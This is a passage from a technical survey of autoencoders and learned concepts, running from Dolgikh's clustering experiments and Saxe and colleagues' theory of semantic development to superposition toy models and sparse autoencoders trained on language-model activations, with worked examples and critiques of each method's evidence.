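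Dolgikh also reports that the region the codes occupy shrinks during training. In the run with three code units, the sample of codes measured 0.975 by 0.560 by 0.478 at first and about 0.024 by 0.042 by 0.024 after 100 epochs, less than a ten-thousandth of the original volume. PCA does not have this effect, and Dolgikh treats it as a sign that the autoencoder packs the data into a compact structure.

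However, as in a linear autoencoder, the decoder can undo any change in the scale of the code. If the encoder's outputs are 22 times smaller and the weights in the first decoding layer are 22 times larger, the reconstructions are the same. This shrinks the volume of a three-number code by a factor of $22^3 = 10{,}648$, about as much as in the experiment, while the clusters keep their shapes and relative distances. The encoder can easily make this change because its last layer uses a variant of ReLU, whose output shrinks by a factor of 22 when its input does. PCA can't shrink its code in this way because its directions have a fixed length of 1.

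The timing doesn't support a connection either, since the volume changed by only about 7% between epochs 40 and 100, while the number of visible clusters rose from 10 to 13. A better measure would be the distance between clusters divided by their width, which rescaling doesn't change.

### New categories from 60 or 70 examples

The most practical part of the 2018 paper is a method for learning a new category from few labels:

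1. Train the autoencoder without labels and find the clusters in its code.
2. Take ten labelled examples of the new category and note which clusters they fall into.
3. Add a few artificial points near the centre of each cluster, marked as inside or outside the category.
4. Run 10 to 15 rounds, each adding five labelled examples from the category and five from outside it, and retrain the classifier each time.

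The total is 60 or 70 examples of the category and somewhat fewer from outside it.

| Category | Sessions in the category | Correctly recognised (%) | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 12,000 | 97.2 | 6.4 |
| Web | 12,000 | 98.6 | 4.7 |
| Time requests (NTP) | 760 | 98.8 | 6.1 |
| Messenger | 1,200 | 91.9 | 7.8 |
| Newton, a learning console | 220 | 92.8 | 9.2 |
| Xbox | 2,300 | 88.7 | 9.6 |

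The first two rows are from the labelled dataset and the rest are from the live network. These are good results for so few labels, but when a category is rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Dolgikh tested the time requests against more than 200,000 other sessions. At a false-positive rate of 6.1%, that gives about 12,000 false alarms and some 750 correct detections, so only about one in 17 of the sessions assigned to the category belonged to it.

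The figures are averages over ten runs after outliers were removed, and the paper does not compare the method with PCA. The clusters do seem to have helped in one case, the Newton console, where adding three to five artificial points per cluster lowered the false-positive rate by several percentage points. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the clusters are useful, because it compares the same method with and without them. Testing more applications, and clusters from a PCA code, would make the evidence stronger.

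### Aerial photographs and geometric shapes

Dolgikh (2020), in *Low-Dimensional Representations in Generative Self-Learning Models*, then used about 1,100 aerial photographs that people had sorted by terrain type. One autoencoder reduced each photograph to 576 numbers, and a second reduced those to three. The table gives each category's extent in the code relative to the whole sample, and a classifier's F1 score after ordinary training and after a single labelled example. Guessing would score about 0.5.

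| Category | Relative extent | F1, ordinary training | F1, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Fields | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Water | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Roads | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Excavations | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Vehicles | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

Trees, fields and water occupy compact regions of the code, and one example is enough to learn something about them. Vehicles are scattered over most of it. Dolgikh suggests that "vehicle" may cover several of the network's own categories, or that the network and the dataset were too small. Another possible explanation is that the loss adds up errors over the whole picture, so encoding a lake that fills the frame reduces it much more than encoding a car that covers a few pixels. If this is right, whether something gets its own region depends on how much of the picture it fills, regardless of whether people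 have a word for it.

Even the codes of the compact categories lay on thin curved sheets stacked closely together, rather than in separate clusters. Dolgikh compares the sheets to the layers of an onion. This arrangement is quite different from the 2018 hypothesis, in which the network stores each concept in its own compact region.

Dolgikh's *Characteristics of Categorized Latent Representations in Unsupervised Generative Learning* uses the same photographs and compares the three-number code with the 576 numbers it came from. Mean shift found 46 clusters in the code and 210 in the 576 numbers. Given one to three labelled examples, classifiers that used the 576 numbers accepted nearly every member of a category but also about three quarters of everything else. They would be right about 60% of the time on a set with equal numbers of members and non-members. With the three-number code, the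 figure for water rises to about 85%. The code also gives better results for fields, forest, construction and vehicles, but worse results for roads, at 55% against 62% with the 576 numbers.

The short code helps a learner that has almost no labels, but it is unclear whether a deep autoencoder is needed to produce it. Dolgikh chose three code units because the first three principal components accounted for over 95% of the variation in the 576 numbers. PCA with three components was therefore the obvious comparison, but neither paper includes it. The second paper's control experiment used random numbers instead of photographs, and the autoencoder failed to compress them. That failure was certain in advance, since three numbers can't encode 576 unrelated ones, and it isn't evidence about whether the clusters match concepts.

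In *Topology of Conceptual Representations in Unsupervised Generative Models*, Dolgikh used artificial images for a cleaner test. He trained a 21-layer autoencoder with three code units on pictures of circles, triangles and plain grey backgrounds that differed in size and contrast. Each type had a connected region of the code. The average of several circles' codes decoded to a circle, and points between two regions decoded to mixtures of the two shapes. But unlike the regions, the individual code units were not meaningful in this experiment, because moving along one axis could change the size, the contrast or the type of shape, depending on the starting point.

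In a 2025 conference paper, Dolgikh and Sliusarenko used images of seven types of coloured shape and a code of six units with a sparsity penalty, which left about three units active per image. They grouped the images by which units were most active and looked for clusters within each group. Over 90% of the images in a cluster were of the same type. However, the largest groups had between 11 and 23 clusters each, for only seven types of shape. High purity is easier to reach with many small clusters, and it would be 100% if every image were its own cluster. The number of clusters and the types they represented also differed between trained networks. The researchers later merged clusters of the same type, so the original clusters were finer than the categories a person would name.

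### Why broad distinctions come first

These experiments don't explain why training to reconstruct should group similar things, but a theory of a closely related network does. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) studied networks that receive the identity of an item, such as "canary", and learn to output its properties. The networks have one hidden layer, and every layer is linear. Such a network can compute only what a single linear layer could, but it learns in a different order.

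Their example has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. A slightly extended version makes the arithmetic simple:

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, the matrix operation behind PCA, splits this table into independent patterns called modes. Each mode assigns a number to every item and has a strength $s$, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. The mode that separates animals from plants assigns the four items the values $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. To find $s^2$, we multiply the entries in each column by these values, add them up, square the total, and sum the squares over all columns. "Moves" and "has roots"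 contribute 1 each, the four properties unique to one item contribute $\tfrac14$ each, and "grows" contributes nothing, so $s^2 = 3$ and $s = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. For the mode that separates the canary from the salmon, only "flies" and "swims" contribute, and $s = 1$.

Training strengthens each mode separately. A mode's strength in the network, $a$, is the product of a weight $u$ in the first layer and a weight $w$ in the second. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other one and to the remaining error:

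$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = w\,(s - uw), \qquad \tau \frac{dw}{dt} = u\,(s - uw),$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. If both weights start out equal and small, they stay equal, so $a = u^2$ and

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a).$$

Growth is slow while $a$ is small, then fast, and stops when $a$ reaches $s$. The time to grow from a starting value $a_0$ to $s/2$ is $\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)$, so strong modes finish first. The last column of the table gives this time for $a_0 = 0.01$, in units of $\tau$.

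| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | + | + | + | + | 2.65 | 1.05 |
| Animal or plant | + | + | − | − | 1.73 | 1.49 |
| Bird or fish | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| Tree or flower | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1.00 | 2.30 |

The network learns to tell animals from plants before it learns to tell birds from fish, though nobody gave it these categories. Earlier simulations with nonlinear networks had shown the same order. In a network with a single layer of weights, all modes approach their final strength at the same rate, so depth causes the stages.

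The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. Once the network has learned the first two modes but not yet the third, it does not distinguish the canary from the salmon and outputs 0.5 for "flies" for both. With the starting values above, the stages overlap and the error for the salmon peaks at about 0.3 before it disappears. Saxe and colleagues relate this to young children who believe that worms have bones.

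An autoencoder differs in that its input is the list of properties itself, and these are correlated, whereas the theory assumes uncorrelated inputs. For a linear autoencoder the same calculation gives

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2s^2 a\,(1 - a).$$

The modes are learned in the same order but with wider gaps, because the speed now depends on the square of the strength. They are half learned at 0.33, 0.77, 2.30 and 2.30.

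The width of the code then determines where the process stops. By the 1989 theorem, a linear autoencoder with two code units keeps only the two strongest modes. The canary and the salmon both have the code $(1.32, 0.87)$ along these modes, and the oak and the rose both have $(1.32, -0.87)$. The codes therefore form two clusters, animals and plants, without labels. This is a plausible mechanism for the kind of grouping that Dolgikh observed. It also suggests why PCA did nearly as well, since the modes of a linear autoencoder are the directions that PCA finds (apart from PCA's usual step of centring the data on zero).

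As in the 1989 result, however, the units of the code need not match the modes. Animals will form a cluster in the code even if no single unit represents "animal".

Nor is every category strong enough to be learned. Saxe and colleagues consider a table of $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties in which a category of $K_o$ items shares $K_f$ properties. Members have each of these properties with probability $p$, and the background probability is $q$. The network learns the category only if its coherence is above 1:

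$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}} .$$

With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties, $p = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, a category of 40 items that share 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, and the network partly learns it. A category of 30 items that share 30 properties has a coherence of 0.71, which the network cannot distinguish from noise. Dogs are a better candidate for a cluster than things that are red and cannot swim, because dogs share many properties and those things share few others. People also tend to name coherent categories, which would explain why clusters often look familiar. But coherence depends on which properties are in the table, and cars have very little coherence as a category when those properties are pixels.

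### Depth and the breadth of the data

The four items above differ in few ways, and so do the sessions and shapes in the experiments. Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute abstraction*, argue that this matters because a deep network develops abstract representations only if its training data are also broad. Their example is naturalists who know the animals of one continent and then discover another. The naturalists need new broad distinctions, and because their description has limited room, they have to drop some fine ones.

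They turn this into a mathematical operation on codes whose units are either 0 or 1, ordered from the broadest feature to the most detailed. The operation adds a new broad feature that is on half the time, moves the others down one place, and drops the most detailed. It also makes the all-zero code more common, so that the average amount of information stays the same. Repeating the operation leads to the same final distribution whatever the starting point. That distribution is closely related to the Hierarchical Feature Model, in which the probability of a code $s$ is

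$$h(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-g\, m_s},$$

where $m_s$ is the position of the most detailed active feature, $g$ is a constant and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With three features and $g = 1$, the code 000 has a probability of 54% and 100 has 20%. The codes 010 and 110 have 7% each, and the four codes that end in 1 have just under 3% each. Nothing in the formula refers to the content of the data. Orientale Caputo and colleagues therefore treat closeness to this final distribution as a measure of how abstract a code is.

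They tested the idea by training autoencoders of different depths with 12 code units, first on images of the handwritten digit 2, then on shifted and rotated 2s, all ten digits, digits with letters, and finally digits and letters with pictures of clothing. The distribution of codes came closer to the predicted one as the networks got deeper and the data more varied. In the network with six hidden layers trained on the broadest data, the ten most common codes were the ten that the theory ranks highest.

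The researchers have a fair amount of freedom in the comparison, since they choose the order of the units, the meaning of 0 and 1 in each, and the value of $g$ to suit the theory. The effect of broader data is also hard to separate from the effect of more training. Every network made ten passes through its data, and the broadest collection has about 40 times as many images as the digit 2 alone, so its network had many more updates. In a second type of network, a deep stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, broader data brought the codes at a given depth closer to the prediction only up to a point, after which they moved away from it.

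Even if the hypothesis is right, this kind of abstraction is a statistical property of the whole code, so a code could match the formula perfectly without having any unit or region that a person could name. The work does give a reason to doubt that a small autoencoder trained on triangles and circles can settle how abstract concepts form.

### Learning by acting

The training task may matter as much as the data. In *Fast Concept Mapping*, Clay, König and colleagues (2021) compared three networks with the same encoder and 256 code units on images from a video game in which a player explores a tower containing doors, keys and other objects. One was an autoencoder, and another was a classifier trained with labels. The third controlled the player and received no points for success. Its reward was the error of a separate network that predicted what the player would see next and inferred which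 action the player had taken. This reward encouraged exploration.

To look for a concept such as "door to the next level", Clay and colleagues took five example images and noted which pairs of code units were active together. The ten most consistent pairs defined the concept. A new image counted as an instance if it activated enough of these pairs, with more consistent pairs given more weight. They tested each of six concepts on 250 images that showed it and 250 that did not.

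The exploring agent's code gave better results than the autoencoder's on all six concepts, and its results were about as good as the classifier's. The agent did poorly on keys and the doors they open, which it had not yet learned to use. This fits the idea that a network represents what its task requires.

The density of the autoencoder's code can't alone explain its result, because the classifier's code was also dense and the method worked well on it. The method may still have favoured the agent, since only about 8 of the agent's 256 units were active at a time, and pairs of active units are much more distinctive in such a sparse code. A more likely reason for the autoencoder's result is the one that applies to vehicles in aerial photographs. A key takes up far fewer pixels than the walls and floors. A door matters to an agent that has to get through it, however small it looks on the screen.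 But the six concepts were all objects relevant to playing the game, and an autoencoder might do better on the colour of the walls or the lighting.

### Who names the concept

In all these studies a person supplied the names. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that this is a problem of principle. One of the paper's image classifiers has a unit that responds to aeroplanes, although "aeroplane" was not among its labels. Räz points out that it takes human interpretation to say the network has learned the concept "aeroplane". Where a person sees a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Both descriptions fit the same region of the picture, and we cannot tell which is right from examples in which planes and shiny tubes always occur together. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised the same difficulty about translating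 the words of an unknown language.

A second difficulty is that when a researcher compares a unit with a fixed set of concepts and reports the best match, that match may still be wrong, because the set may not contain the right description. Räz criticizes the methods for finding out which concepts a network has, but does not conclude that networks learn nothing like concepts. Räz accepts the evidence that they learn relations between concepts, such as the relation between fur, paws and cats.

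Both difficulties apply to the clusters of internet sessions. The labels on the live network came from port numbers, which indicate the program in use, so the only available names were those of programs. The region that Dolgikh coloured as "Messenger" might equally be the region of short sessions with small packets at irregular intervals. That description is closer to the autoencoder's input, which consisted of 22 statistics about packets.

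As partial remedies, Räz proposes checking whether independent methods find the same concept and using synthetic data in which the intermediate concepts are known. For the internet sessions, a researcher could generate messenger sessions with unusually large packets and see where their codes fall. If they fall among the file transfers, the region labelled "messenger" represents a pattern of packets, and "messenger" was just the closest available label.

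## Sparse autoencoders trained on other networks, 2022 to 2024

The autoencoders described so far learned from data such as photographs, drawings and records of internet traffic. In 2022, interpretability researchers began training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of language models instead. They hoped that each latent would stand for one feature of the model, and they usually made the codes much wider than the input.

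Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of activations for each token. Its layers read this vector, called the residual stream, and add their results to it. Some of the layers are MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), whose neurons each apply a nonlinear function. An SAE can take either the residual stream or the activations of the MLP neurons as its input.

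Many neurons are polysemantic, which limits the simpler approach of reading them directly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

### How a network can store more features than dimensions

Superposition would explain such neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network could represent each feature with one of these directions, with some interference between them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a small network to see whether training produces this arrangement.

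Their toy model is itself an autoencoder. It compresses $n$ numbers into $m$ and reconstructs them with the same weights:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 .$$

Each input $x_i$ represents a feature. It is 0 with probability $S$ and otherwise drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The constant $I_i$ is the feature's importance, and column $i$ of $W$ is its direction in the code.

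If a network has to encode two equally important features as one number, it could store the first and always output the average for the second. It could also give them opposite directions, with $W = (1, -1)$. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, the code is 0.8 and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.8) = 0.8$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.8) = 0$, which is correct. If only the second is active, at 0.5, the code is $-0.5$ and the outputs are 0 and 0.5, also correct. This fails only when both are active. For example, $(0.8, 0.5)$ has the code 0.3 and is reconstructed as $(0.3, 0)$.

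If each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, the average loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$ for storing one feature and $p^2/3$ for storing both in opposite directions. These losses are 0.031 and 0.003 when $p = 0.1$, and 0.083 and 0.333 when $p = 1$. Sharing the dimension gives a lower loss when $p$ is below $4/7$, or about 57%.

The ReLU makes this possible by removing the negative output. Without it, the toy model is a linear autoencoder, which never gains from storing more features than its code has dimensions.

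Elhage and colleagues then trained the model to encode five features of varying importance in two numbers. When the features were always active, the model stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature adds about 0.31 times its value to each neighbour. The model learned a slightly negative bias that cuts off most of this interference.

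In a larger model, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the number of features per dimension stayed at two over a wide range of sparsity, because opposite pairs are so efficient. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this geometry is specific to their toy model, and they say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. The experiments show that training can produce superposition, but they do not measure how common it is in language models.

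The toy model also shows that some features may be impossible to recover, because an autoencoder cannot find a direction for a feature that the network does not store. When two features are usually active together and the model is short of dimensions, it stores only their sum and loses the difference. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important features and distinguishes full representation from partial representation, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions but still drops some.

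Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron that helps predict the next token in four equally likely situations, A to D, each with its own correct token. If the neuron is active only in A, the model can give the correct token probability 1 in A but must split its probability evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is active in both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Partly for this reason, Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to build language models with readable neurons and turned to SAEs.

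### The sparse autoencoder

Bricken and colleagues' SAE has one encoding layer and one decoding layer. For an activation vector $x$,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its direction (a vector of length 1), $b$ and $c$ are biases, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. This is the L1 penalty, which favoured the right axes when causes were rare and strong, as in the 1996 work on photographs.

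The L1 penalty also makes every active latent too small. If a single latent has to reconstruct $x = 3d$, the loss is $(3 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 3 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the latent outputs 2.5 instead of 3. The penalty also reduces any contribution smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided the penalty with an older activation function, TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest values:

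$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(x - b)\big), \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 .$$

With $k = 2$, TopK turns the values $(0.3, 2.0, 0.1, 1.4)$ into $(0, 2.0, 0, 1.4)$. The researchers tested for shrinkage by fixing which latents were active and then searching for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. On average, these activations were larger than the encoder's own in L1 autoencoders, but not in TopK ones. TopK also gave better reconstructions for the same number of active latents. Its drawback is that it uses exactly $k$ latents for every token, regardless of how much there is to represent.

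Researchers had reasons to keep this network much simpler than the deep autoencoders of 2006. Because the decoder is linear, latent $i$ always contributes $z_i d_i$ to the reconstruction, whatever the values of the other latents. A researcher can therefore remove that contribution from the language model by replacing $x$ with $x - z_i d_i$, or strengthen it by adding more of $d_i$. With several nonlinear decoding layers, a latent's contribution would depend on the other latents, and there would be no fixed direction to add or remove.

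The case for a simple encoder is different. Bricken and colleagues tried more powerful methods of sparse coding, which search for the best code for each input. They worried that such a method could extract features from the activations that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder resembles one of the model's own MLP layers, so it should be about as good at reading features as the model is. It is also cheap enough to train on billions of examples. (Researchers later tried SAEs with more layers.)

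### When only one sparse code fits

A sparse autoencoder with 4,096 latents has to infer 4,096 values from the activations of 512 neurons. Infinitely many codes give the same reconstruction, so the values can't be determined without further assumptions. Assuming that the code is sparse can rule out all but one.

Suppose the directions are known and at most $k$ latents are active at once. If every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, then only one such code fits. To see why, suppose two codes $z$ and $z'$ both reconstruct $x$ exactly. Their difference satisfies

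$$\sum_i (z_i - z'_i)\, d_i = 0,$$

and has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. Independent directions can add up to zero only if all their weights are zero, so $z$ and $z'$ are the same.

Three directions in a plane show where this stops working:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0, 1), \qquad d_3 = (0.6, 0.8).$$

Any two of them are independent, so a code with one active latent is unique. The point $(1.2, 1.6)$ equals $2d_3$, and no multiple of $d_1$ or $d_2$ reaches it. Two active latents would require four independent directions, and a plane has only two. The point $(1.2, 2.6)$ equals $d_2 + 2d_3$, but it also equals $1.2d_1 + 2.6d_2$. The L1 penalty is 3 for the first code and 3.8 for the second, so training would favour the first even if the second had produced the data. (The rule that activations can't be negative sometimes helps. If the three directions were 120 degrees apart, each point would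 have only one code with at most two active latents.)

In higher dimensions, codes can have many more active latents and still be unique. If 4,096 directions in a 512-dimensional space are in general position, any 512 of them are linearly independent, and codes with up to 256 active latents are unique. This guarantee is fragile because some directions may be nearly dependent and SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately. Finding the sparsest code is also computationally hard in general, and a single encoding layer can only approximate it.

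This assumes that the directions are known, but an SAE also has to learn them. Learning them requires further conditions on the data, which must contain many different combinations of active features. Suppose every input has one of two colours, red or blue, and one of two shapes, circle or square, and the network represents these four features along perpendicular directions of length 1. A dictionary with one latent for each feature represents a red circle with two active latents, for a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. A dictionary with one latent for each combination, such as "red circle", also has four latents and reconstructs every input perfectly, but only one latent is active at a time, at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The penalty is lower, so training favours the combinations over the true features.

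*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports this kind of failure in practice. SAEs trained on small toy models learned combinations of the true features at every learning rate and penalty strength tried. The problem largely remained even when true features appeared on their own three quarters of the time.

### A recovery test with known features

An early test of the method gave a more favourable result. In Conjecture's 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge made artificial activations from known features. The features were 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, and each example was the sum of about five of them, each scaled by a strength between 0 and 1.

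They then trained an SAE on the sums and compared its directions with the true ones. For each true direction $g_j$, they took the most similar learned direction and averaged over all $G$ features:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{j=1}^{G} \max_i \cos(g_j, d_i).$$

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. With a suitable penalty, the SAE recovered the features almost completely, which slightly surprised the researchers. It did so even with up to eight times as many latents as features. The penalty could vary about tenfold without much harm. When it was too weak, however, the SAE reconstructed the data well but recovered the features poorly, so the researchers could not tell from reconstruction error alone whether the method had worked.

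The score considers only the best match for each true feature, so a dictionary could contain hundreds of directions that match nothing and still score 1. A researcher who does not know the true features would be unable to tell those extra directions from the correct ones.

The team next trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a six-layer language model with 31 million weights. Since the true features were unknown, they compared dictionaries of different sizes, reasoning that dictionaries would agree if they had found the true features but could be wrong in many different ways. On the artificial data, dictionaries of adequate size agreed closely. On the language model, the similarity between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4. The team listed several possible reasons, including dictionaries that were too small, insufficient training, noise, and the possibility that real features are not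 single consistent directions. Sharkey later attributed the poor results to insufficient training.

### Four studies of language models

Larger studies soon followed. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked with small open models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, chose a single-layer model because they could analyse it thoroughly. In 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to one of Anthropic's commercial models in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and Gao and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4.

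| Study | Model | Input to the SAE | Latents | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M, Pythia-410M | Mainly the residual stream | 0.5 to 8 times the input's width | Single coordinates, random directions, PCA, ICA |
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | 512 MLP neurons | 512 to 131,072, mainly 4,096 | Neurons, a model with shuffled weights |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | Neurons |
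| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 | Residual stream, later layers | Up to 16 million | Single coordinates, other types of SAE |

Latents that never activate became a serious problem as the dictionaries grew. In Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs, about 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they did not activate on a sample of ten million tokens, so the largest SAE had only about 12 million working latents. Gao and colleagues kept the share down to 7% with 16 million latents by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder's directions and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reduce the remaining error.

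### Scoring descriptions automatically

Nobody can read millions of latents, so researchers had language models describe them and score the descriptions. OpenAI researchers had introduced the procedure for neurons, and Cunningham and colleagues adapted it as follows:

1. Run the language model on 50,000 short pieces of text, each 64 tokens long, and record the latent's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
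2. Show GPT-4 five of the pieces on which the latent is most active, together with the activations, and ask for a description.
3. Give only the description to GPT-3.5, and have it predict the activation on every token of ten other pieces, five that activate the latent strongly and five random ones.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. This is the automated interpretability score.

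A perfect prediction would score 1, and one unrelated to the activations would score about 0. The examples below are the first five latents of one dictionary. The latents are in arbitrary order, so the first five are a fairer sample than hand-picked examples.

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
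| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

These scores are modest, and the second description is useless. But across 150 latents or directions per method, the SAE's average score in the early layers was well above those of single coordinates, random directions, PCA and ICA. The advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE was barely better than the alternatives. Single coordinates of the residual stream scored no better than random directions, as expected, since no nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately there.

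Dictionaries scored about as high when they had fewer latents than the activations had dimensions, though they reconstructed less of the input. A high score is therefore weak evidence about whether the model's features are in superposition.

A description that is too broad can also score well. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" scores highly. Suppose the ten test pieces, 640 tokens in all, contain five such phrases and one other "stop". Predicting full activation on all six gives a correlation of 0.91. In ordinary text, other uses of "stop" might be ten times as common as these phrases, and the same prediction would then give only 0.30. The test score barely reflects this error because half of the pieces activate the unit strongly, and the random pieces rarely contain the word. Gao and colleagues warn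 that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

Polysemantic neurons often look consistent at their highest activations. Bricken and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing examples from a latent's whole range of activation. One of the researchers scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which, and the team regarded those scoring above 8 as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the scorer could not even form a guess. Latents also received higher automated scores. In another test, Claude read a description of each latent or neuron and judged which tokens it made more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

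Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate, from 0 to 3, how well the text that activated a latent matched the latent's description. This measures whether the concept is present when the latent is active, but not whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present. One of the latents they examined this way responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. They chose the latents for this test because they were easy to describe.

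To check for known concepts, Gao and colleagues collected 61 classification tasks, such as recognising the sentiment or language of a text. For each task they found the single latent that predicted the answer best. These latents did much better than the best coordinates of the residual stream, and larger dictionaries generally did better than smaller ones. Like the 2011 search for a face unit, this test selects the best of many units, so it doesn't show how well a typical one does. Gao and colleagues also report that many random activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

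### Adding and removing latents

An interpretable latent might reflect only a pattern in the text that the language model never uses. Researchers can test whether the model uses the latent by changing it and observing the model's output. This test is independent of the SAE's training, which uses no information about what the model does with the activations afterwards.

Bricken and colleagues carried out this check in detail on a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The researchers also fixed the latent at its highest value while the model continued a sequence of the numbers 1 to 10, and the model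 produced Arabic script.

Cunningham and colleagues compared how efficiently different methods locate the information behind a particular behaviour. Given the text "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on the same text with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and saved the activations of the latents. They then transferred these activations to the original run, one latent at a time, until the model's predictions resembled those for "Vanessa". This took fewer changes with SAE latents than with principal components. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the advantage came from the penalty.

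Templeton and colleagues changed Claude 3 Sonnet's behaviour in the same way, using latents that included some related to deception, sycophancy and bias. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of such latents, because a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

These interventions show that the model's later layers respond to the directions, but not that a direction is one of the model's own features. If the model had separate features for Arabic and Hebrew and an SAE learned their sum, adding that direction would make both scripts more likely, and the description "Middle Eastern scripts" would pass the test. The red-circle latent from the earlier example would also pass.

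### What the reconstruction loses

An SAE can describe only the part of the activations that it reconstructs. To find out how much the missing part matters, researchers replace the activations with the reconstruction and let the language model continue from there. Doing this in one layer of Pythia-70M made the model considerably worse, raising its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among) from 25 to 40.

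Bricken and colleagues compared the damage with that from deleting the MLP layer. With 4,096 latents, the reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and with 131,072 latents it preserved 94.5%. For GPT-4, the same kind of calculation gives 98.2%, but Gao and colleagues point out that deleting the residual stream destroys the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. They suggest estimating the computation needed to train a model that predicts text equally well. By this measure, GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

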